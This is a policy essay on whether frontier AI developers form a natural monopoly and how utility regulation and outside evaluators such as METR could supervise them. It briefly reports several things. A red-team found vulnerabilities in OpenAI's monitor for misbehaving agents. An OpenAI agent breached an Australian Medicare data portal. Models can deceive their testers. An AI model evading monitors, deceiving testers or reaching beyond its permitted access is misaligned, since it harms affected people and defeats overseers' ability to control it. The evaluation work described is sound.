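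Their case much better supports the claim that duplication costs little. In the earlier waterworks example, a second firm raised the total cost of supplying 60 units by half. Here it raises the cost by a sixth, and in return customers get a choice of products and some protection against high prices. Narechania himself accepts that competition in software wastes less than competition between power grids, because the fixed costs are lower.

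The cost of duplication depends on whether research counts as a fixed cost. If each developer also had to spend $5 billion on research, one developer would need $11 billion in total and two would need $17 billion between them. Revenue of $13 billion would then support only one developer.

New information from Anthropic suggests that research deserves more attention than the final training run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, adds that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high and that recent progress has come more from better algorithms than from extra computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that the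 total includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, not much more than OpenAI spent on GPT-4. That is far below the trend Korinek and Vipra described in 2024. Spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years, and simple extrapolation implied a trillion-dollar model by 2030.

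A developer that already knows the best methods may therefore need less money for a training run than the early studies assumed. But finding those methods takes experiments, many of which fail, and published training costs usually exclude these experiments. Rivals avoid much of this expense if they can quickly learn what the leader has discovered. Otherwise, the main barrier to entry is secret knowledge, which is harder for an outsider to price than a data centre.

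Research by several developers isn't all duplication. Goldstein and Salib point out that leading experts disagree about how to improve AI, so competing laboratories test ideas that a single one might never try. A lone developer would spend less but might also discover less. If it did, one developer and several would not be producing the same thing, so their costs would not be directly comparable.

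To test the cost claim properly, an economist would need accounts that separate final training runs, research and inference, and an estimate of what two developers would save by merging. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, which would supply part of those accounts.

### Whether one developer is winning

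No developer had taken over the market by late 2026. Willison reports that in October Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. Kimi cost half as much as Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by early December, after new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

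The gap can therefore look small or large depending on the month, and Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in time instead, using a separate index designed for long-term comparisons. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

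Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* traces the gap further back and finds that it was widest, at nearly 10 months, for DeepSeek V3. Goldstein and Salib had described that model, their main example, as only slightly behind OpenAI's best. The example was weaker than they thought, but the gap has since narrowed, which supports their general argument.

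The gap is larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A six-month-old model may be good enough for summarising a report, but a company defending its network against attackers with the newest model may not be able to wait for open-weight models to catch up. A developer could therefore have real market power over some customers even while others have plenty of choice.

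Any such advantage loses value quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or roughly by half every three months. The estimate covers the cost of using a model, not what a newcomer would have to spend to train one. But the decline limits how long a developer can charge a high price for the same level of performance.

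Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly depends largely on whether fast followers can keep up with the leaders. One way to do so is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic and others accuse Chinese developers of relying on it. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese companies went about two months without a notable release, which some observers took as confirmation of that reliance. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) replies in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved Kimi despite the defences, and that the company attributes the earlier Kimi K3 to its own architecture. The new release shows that the defences did not stop progress, but it does not show how much distillation contributed before or after they took effect. If followers do depend on the leaders' outputs, the leaders could slow them down by restricting access.

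Strong competition today also doesn't rule out a monopoly later, as the price wars among the early railways showed. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that, according to many observers, AI prices barely covered the cost of answering queries. Goldstein and Salib attribute the developers' losses mainly to investment in research and growth. It would help to know whether each model earns enough over its short life to cover the cost of its training and a fair share of the research. If models regularly don't, some developers will eventually have to leave the market.

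Market power can also come from customers' habits, which technical scores don't measure. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's services, both of which used GPT-4, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. A year later, OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, although users comparing its best model with Google's preferred OpenAI's answer only about 55 per cent of the time. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) stresses that the economic benefits of AI depend partly on users being able to switch easily. The clearest evidence of durable market power would be a firm keeping its prices higher, with no matching improvement in quality, without losing customers or drawing in new competitors. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* finds that such power has not yet appeared.

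### Chips and cloud computing

Competition between models can exist alongside a near-monopoly in the equipment they run on. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips most developers use. A few other suppliers have similar positions, including ASML in the machines that print chips and TSMC in chip manufacturing.

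A high market share doesn't prove that one company could supply chips more cheaply than several could. Like a model, a chip costs a lot to develop and much less for each additional copy, but Nvidia's customers also rely on its software, which makes switching harder. Google designs its own AI chips, and AMD and Intel are trying to catch up. Goldstein and Salib accept that chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than models, but do not predict whether this will last.

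The markets also affect each other. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Google was Anthropic's preferred one. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, examine the risk that a firm which dominates one layer will extend its power to another. Free model weights offer only limited protection against this, since anyone who downloads them still needs chips to run them. So even if the market for models were found to be competitive, the AI industry as a whole might not be.

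### A lead that feeds on itself

A developer could also become dominant without a cost advantage in serving customers. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that models able to improve themselves, even slightly, could change the market entirely. Technical progress would become rapid and sustained, and only an incumbent that invested even more heavily could keep its lead.

A developer's lead can grow in capability while staying the same length in time. If each developer's pace depends only on how good its own AI is, one that is four months behind will stay four months behind, however fast they progress. But the difference in capability will grow as progress speeds up. In Epoch AI's data, a four-month lag has recently meant a gap of about 8 points on its index. If everyone's progress doubled in speed, the same lag would mean a gap of about 16. For a product sold by subscription, the leader might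 be able to charge higher prices for a few months, but a system that can break into computer networks or carry out research might give its owner power that rivals can't check.

The lag between the leader and its followers grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips or methods that others can't copy. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though most of Anthropic's training runs have been smaller than outsiders assumed. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments, and AI that designs good experiments would make that advantage more valuable. Followers can shorten the lag by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers or distilling its models.

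Developers already treat their research methods as worth hiding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. This shows that the company thinks rivals could learn something useful, but those rivals may already have similar methods.

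If even rivals with similar money and chips fell further behind over several generations of models, that would be evidence of a runaway lead. The public record from late 2024 to late 2026 instead shows open-weight models narrowing the gap. But it covers only released models, and Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that was pulling away might keep its best model for its own research, which would stop rivals from distilling it and hide the lead from public comparisons.

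## Utility rules applied to a dominant AI developer

Lawyers could argue for treating a dominant AI developer as a public utility even if it were not a natural monopoly. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, explains that American law never had a mechanical test for public utilities. Lawmakers reasoned by analogy, and at various times they counted railways, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses as utilities. Most of these businesses provided a service that many other activities depended on and faced limited competition. Natural monopoly is one possible reason for limited competition, but network effects or the cost of switching suppliers can also be enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he expects intelligence to become a utility like electricity or water.

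Law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania set out the best-known proposal in a 2024 law journal article. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief based on an earlier version of the article, they divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They suggest several tools from utility law and discuss which layers each might suit.

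| Tool | What it would require | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | A developer serves similar customers on the same terms, including its own applications | Favouring its own products or cutting off a competitor |
| Separation | A company in one layer stays out of another, so a cloud provider could not also sell models | The conflict of interest behind such favouritism |
| Interoperability | Companies make their systems work together | Customers who cannot afford to switch |
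| Duty to serve | A company serves everyone who asks, even those who cost more to serve | Neglect of unprofitable customers |
| Price control | A regulator sets or caps the company's prices | Monopoly prices |
| Public provision | The government offers computing power or data alongside private suppliers | High prices and neglect of unprofitable uses |

A duty to serve is less relevant to AI than to electricity. Running a power line to a remote farm costs far more than running one to a city flat, but answering a question from either place costs a developer about the same. A developer might instead neglect speakers of less common languages, or companies that compete with it.

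### Windsurf and equal treatment

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, build their case for equal treatment on a dispute between Anthropic and Windsurf, which sold a programming assistant that ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to some Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code.

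Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another company bought the rest of the business. Windsurf's customers could choose Claude again by November 2025, but the cut-off had shown other start-ups that a supplier could cut them off too.

Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a law that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. A developer could not give its own affiliates priority when computing power was scarce, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. The developer could still sell faster service at a higher price, block fraud and refuse customers controlled by foreign adversaries.

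They say such a rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That would depend on whether a court thought Windsurf, which OpenAI was about to buy, was "similarly situated" to other customers. Anthropic might have argued that OpenAI could use the access to train its own models on Claude's outputs. The regulator would then have to decide, largely from evidence that Anthropic held, whether that was a real concern or an excuse.

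The draft law covers every company, however small, that offers a foundation model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) considers imposing such duties only where customers cannot switch without substantial re-engineering or a loss of quality, and where the supplier competes with them and can disadvantage them through speed, features or access to models. Windsurf offered more than 20 models, which suggests that switching was easy, but the users who left evidently did not think the other models were good enough.

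The EU's Digital Markets Act already stops large platforms from favouring their own products. However, the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

### Separation, interoperability and public provision

Sitaraman and Narechania argue that separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment because officials only have to check which businesses a company is in. They think the case is strongest for separating cloud computing from models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer all three. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, includes a "Glass-Steagall for AI" in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of its proposals. The name refers to the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking.

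*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett 2026) objects that partnerships between cloud companies and developers are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies provide money and computing power and developers specialise in models. A separation rule could preserve some of this division of labour by allowing ordinary supply contracts. But if the rule banned investments, developers such as Anthropic would lose one of their main sources of funding.

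The American telephone industry provides some evidence on separation and interoperability. Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* describes how AT&T's Bell System controlled more than 85 per cent of local telephone service and 82 per cent of the equipment market. It forbade customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines. After the federal regulator began to overturn that ban in 1968, a standard telephone jack let anyone make equipment that worked on the network. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the fax machine, answering machine and computer modem followed.

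In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. Over the next four years, the share of equipment these companies bought from AT&T's own manufacturer fell from 92 per cent to 58 per cent. Many people had feared that a break-up would damage Bell Laboratories, whose researchers had won several Nobel prizes. Lawrence cites research that found more patents, and more varied ones, across the industry after the break-up, with no fall in high-quality patents from Bell Laboratories. Electronics was advancing quickly at the time, so the break-up may not explain the whole increase.

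A similar standard for AI would let an application's maker switch models without rewriting its code. The maker would still have to test whether the new model did the job as well, which telephone users never had to do with a new handset.

Public provision would add a competitor instead of restraining an existing one. Sitaraman and Narechania propose government cloud computing and public data for researchers and small companies. They warn that a programme that only bought services from the big cloud companies would strengthen those companies. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would add much, because private investors are spending enormous sums on the same scarce chips and engineers. They would support a government project with a specific goal that the market is unlikely to pursue.

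### Price control

Price control is the tool with the longest record in other industries. The results below are inferences from the theory of regulation, not findings about AI.

Suppose a commission used rate-of-return regulation and treated a developer's chips as its rate base. Investors require a 12 per cent return, and the commission permits 15 per cent. To serve more customers, the developer can either buy $4 billion of chips that last five years or pay engineers $1 billion a year to make its software more efficient. In the first year, the chips cost $800 million in depreciation plus the $480 million that investors require, so the engineers are $280 million cheaper.

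The developer earns nothing extra from hiring the engineers, but if it buys the chips, it earns $120 million more than its investors require, and customers pay $1,400 million instead of $1,000 million. This is the Averch–Johnson effect. In AI, besides wasting money, a rule intended to hold down prices could help the leading developer extend its lead, because it can also use the chips for research.

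A price cap avoids this problem but needs a forecast of how fast costs will fall. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI estimated, a service costing 100 today would cost about 8 in a year and 0.6 in two. Ignoring inflation, the cap would need an X of about 92 per cent to keep up. With an X of 5 per cent, the ceiling would be 95 after one year and 90 after two, which would restrict almost nothing.

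A high X is also risky because the regulator may misjudge how fast costs will fall. Suppose the price ceiling and the cost both start at 100, and the regulator sets X at 92 per cent. After a year the ceiling is 8. If the cost falls tenfold, to 10, the developer loses a fifth of what it spends. If the cost falls 20-fold, to 5, the developer can charge 60 per cent more than its cost. These errors compound each year. The regulator could reset X every few months, but the developer would then have little time to profit from cutting its costs, as under rate-of-return regulation.

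The regulator would also have to define what it was capping. A cubic metre of water is much the same from one year to the next, but a developer may replace its models every few months. If the cap applies to the price per token, the developer can release a model that uses three times as many tokens for each answer. If it applies to the monthly subscription, the developer can reduce how much each subscriber may use. A cap on the price of reaching a particular test score would be more meaningful, but the developer could train its models for that test. For a new capability, the regulator would have no earlier price on which to base a cap.

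Statisticians already adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and a regulator could try to do the same for AI. But the developer's revenue would then depend on the adjustment, and the developer would know more than the regulator about how good its models were.

Both kinds of price control give the developer a reason to hide its progress. If it finds a way to halve the computation needed for each answer, it may delay using it until after a price review, as in the ratchet effect. A safety supervisor would want to know about the method too, because it might also make more powerful models cheaper to train.

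### The innovation objection

Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be a disaster for AI. They worry mainly that a regulator would have to decide what a good model is, either by setting quality standards for a monopolist or by inviting companies to bid for a contract. They would rather let many companies make large bets on different methods.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power encourages innovation. They cite Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, for the idea that companies innovate most when they face competition but can still profit from their discoveries. A developer with the best model might charge high prices for a few months until competitors caught up. Taking those profits away would weaken its reason to develop the next model. They therefore suggest doing nothing about market power, at least for now.

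Their argument depends on followers being able to catch up. If they couldn't, the leader could keep charging high prices without improving its models, so the argument is much weaker when one developer is already dominant. Ramzanali and Rajan worry even about short-lived dominance. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which developers take turns in the lead and each can use its turn to gain lasting control of other markets.

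Goldstein and Salib's main objection does not apply to a neutrality rule, because such a rule does not require a regulator to set prices or choose technologies. They accept that tools designed to increase competition fit their analysis better.

Access rules cannot ignore prices completely. Sitaraman and Narechania call equal pricing an essential part of equal access, because a company could otherwise exclude a competitor by charging it a price it cannot afford. Even equal prices may not be enough. Suppose a model costs its developer $2 to run for one programming task, and the developer charges every application $10, including its own. Each application's own software costs another $1, and the developer sells the finished service for $9. A competitor that matches that price spends $11 and loses $2. The developer's application records the same loss, but the company as a whole spends $3 and makes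 a $6 profit.

To stop this, a regulator could require the developer's own application to cover its costs while paying the same price for the model as other companies. The regulator would need the application's accounts but not the full cost of developing the model, which is much harder to determine. Separating the application business from the developer would remove the problem, because an independent company could not survive such losses.

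### Harms outside the price

Lower prices would not address many of the harms people fear most from AI. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* begins its case for utility regulation with evidence that models could help novices create biological threats and can deceive the people testing them. The victims of an accident or attack may never have been the developer's customers.

In the earlier waterworks example, the marginal cost was 20 and a monopolist charged 60. Suppose instead that the product is an AI service and each unit sold also does an average of 40 in damage to outsiders. The full cost to society is then 60 per unit, so the monopoly price happens to be the best one. A regulator that cut the price to 20 would increase sales from 40 units to 80, and each extra unit would cost society more than it was worth to the buyer.

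In reality the damage would be uneven, and a few users might do nearly all of it. A group planning an attack would probably pay 60 as readily as 20. Checking users and blocking dangerous requests would therefore work better than a high price. But these safeguards cost money, and a price cap rewards a developer for spending less.

Price control does little to limit concentrated power. A developer might use its most capable system only for its own research, and then there would be no price to regulate and no customers to complain. Giving the developer an exclusive franchise in exchange for lower prices, as American states did with electric companies, would entrench its position.

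A rule requiring equal treatment could conflict with caution. A developer might want to give a model with dangerous hacking skills only to a few companies that defend computer networks. A competitor of those companies could object that it was similarly situated and deserved the same access. The developer would need a security exemption from the rule, but it could also use that exemption as an excuse to exclude a rival.

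In a 2023 paper on market concentration, Vipra and Korinek proposed regulating the quality of the most capable models directly where competition was too weak to punish poor products. Regulators would make sure these models met standards for safety, privacy, non-discrimination, reliability and interoperability. Antitrust authorities would separately keep the market open to newcomers and prevent a monopoly in models from spreading to applications.

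This argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice, such as an unreliable service. Competition protects outsiders much less, because a customer may be happy with a model that endangers somebody else. Safety standards for that kind of harm are needed regardless of the number of developers. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that governments should regulate the serious risks of AI, but that antimonopoly rules are the wrong tool for the most important ones.

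Sitaraman and Narechania also discuss licences, another traditional tool of utility law. A government can use licences to ensure safety, as it does with pilots and nuclear plants, or to prevent wasteful competition. The two purposes call for different tests. A safety licence should depend on what a model can do and how well the developer controls it. If applicants also had to show that the market needed another developer, as American truckers once did, the licence would protect existing developers from competition.

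A government can enforce security rules in a market with several competing companies. Lawrence points out that the three largest American mobile networks together handle thousands of law enforcement requests every day, and that smaller networks must also respond to such requests. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, partly because AI companies operate across borders. Mobile networks also keep control of their equipment, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

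### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Competition can make accidents more likely if it pushes developers to release models before they understand the risks. Developers could agree to slow down, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, citing such public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. The suit alleges harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

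AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October 2026, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* called the request "a ruse".

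A safety agreement among developers can look just like a cartel to outsiders. If four developers each planned to spend $5 billion over the next year on a new model, a six-month delay could save each of them up to $2.5 billion in that year and let them sell their current models for longer. The delay might be justified if their tests had revealed a serious danger, but the developers would have most of the evidence.

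The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted official guidance instead, such as a Justice Department letter commenting on a particular plan. One doubted that antitrust agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for banning competitive bidding among engineers. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

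Another expert in the Chamber's survey preferred government regulation of frontier AI in advance. If a public agency limited the pace of development, companies could comply without agreeing with one another to slow down. A temporary ban on training models beyond the current frontier would give trailing companies time to catch up, while an expensive licence for reaching the frontier could keep them out for good.

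## What outside supervisors can learn about an AI developer

A public agency that limited the pace of AI development would depend on the developers for most of its facts. A utility commission also depends on the companies it regulates, but it can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In late 2026, the outsiders who knew the most about a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, had access because the developer had invited them.

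### What a supervisor needs to know

Much of what a safety supervisor would want to know concerns activity inside the company, which customers never see.

| The supervisor needs | What outsiders had by late 2026 | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of released models | Independent tests that anyone with access can run | Agreed methods for measuring the most serious risks |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Tests and scores that some developers shared with evaluators | A right to see every model |
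| Safety spending | Developers' own statements | An outside check |
| Incidents | Developers' disclosures | A way to know how many incidents are missing |
| Pace of internal research | One detailed estimate, for Anthropic | Most of the evidence behind it |

Unreleased models matter to supervisors because a developer can use a model in its own research before selling it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text they produce while reasoning). METR could publish a company's private information only with that company's approval.

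Released models alone can give a misleading picture of a developer's progress. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models could suggest a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That reading no longer fits once he includes the internal models.

Safety spending is hard to measure because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

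Outside supervisors can learn of incidents late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The Harvard economist Roland Fryer notes in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Such a deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident, and a New York law doesn't require anyone to notify the Australian government.

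Developers may not notice every incident. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents inside the company. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### Access by invitation

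Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team.

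In November OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Utility commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | The company's consent | Agreements with the company | Law |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, much as the company's risk team does | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Records relevant to the case |
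| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | A public order with reasons |
| Confidential material | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact it | The commission decides what stays confidential |
| If the company refuses | No power to compel | No power to compel | Penalties, court orders or rejected costs |

A commission gets much of its leverage from its power to reject a utility's costs. A utility that wants customers to pay for a new line has to justify the expense, so withholding evidence may cost it money. An AI developer that withholds evidence from an assessor loses only some public trust. A safety licence could change this by requiring the developer to prove that it can control a model before using it.

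Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's affairs, and their reports are normally confidential. METR, by contrast, has a right to publish but no right of access.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's terms have nevertheless improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an internal company report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions. But Anthropic relaxed the terms voluntarily and could tighten them again. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally compel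 the company to cooperate instead of relying on its consent.

Wider access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

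METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of a developer's internal research so far. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

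METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of test scores. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

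When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, so they measure recent progress less precisely.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in research. It was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

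Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy more of it. This research computing is separate from the computing used to train a finished model. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45,

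where labour includes work done by AI. After allowing for extra research computing, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

If labour and research computing both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would raise progress by 46 per cent, less than half of that increase. But the split depends partly on which input is counted first. Doubling computing alone would raise progress by 37 per cent, leaving 63 per cent to come from labour. And if the company bought the computing because AI was useful, AI is indirectly responsible for computing's share too.

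The dispute affects policy because a limit on research computing would slow progress more if Tadepalli is right. To settle it, a supervisor would need to know how much computing Anthropic uses for experiments and how that has changed. Anthropic lists computing and training information as commercially sensitive.

Outsiders cannot check METR's central judgement because of the redactions. METR had seen intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks, but could not describe them publicly. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's own staff also disagreed to some extent, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development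 amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers, which is plausible. A public agency with a legal duty of confidentiality could read such evidence without passing it on, but voters would then have to trust the agency much as they now have to trust METR.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements about its research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a great deal, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one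 leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Each of Anthropic's statements may have been defensible, but readers of the public version could not have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on the models it expected rather than on what it had observed.

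METR (2026) had already objected in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had received this public criticism before it wrote the August report, and nobody had the power to make it improve its evidence.

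### Fryer's menu

A supervisor that cannot compel disclosure could reward it instead. Fryer argues that regulators often cannot observe an AI developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that developers act strategically because they know this. He also reports that companies have dropped hiring algorithms that worked better than human judgement because the legal risk was too great. In March 2026 he proposed that developers choose between two tracks. A developer that accepts full transparency would face lighter rules, while one that refuses would face strict liability, which means it would pay for any harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

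This is a menu of contracts like those utility regulators have tried. Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion in damage and full transparency would cost a developer $300 million a year, mostly because competitors would copy its methods. The table shows what developers would choose if the lighter rules themselves cost nothing.

| Developer | True yearly chance of an accident | Damages it expects to pay each year | Choice |
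|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and knows it | 1% | $100 million | Secrecy |
| Risky, and knows it | 10% | $1,000 million | Transparency |
| Risky, but believes it is safe | 10% | $100 million | Secrecy |
| Risky, but can pay only $2 billion | 10% | $200 million | Secrecy |

The menu works well in the first two cases. The safe developer keeps its secrets, and the risky one opens its records, so the regulator can examine the developer that most needs scrutiny.

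The third developer doesn't know that it is dangerous, so it can't disclose this. A waterworks knows its own costs fairly well, but an AI developer may have little idea how its next model will behave. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. The menu can reveal what a developer believes about the risk, but that belief may be wrong.

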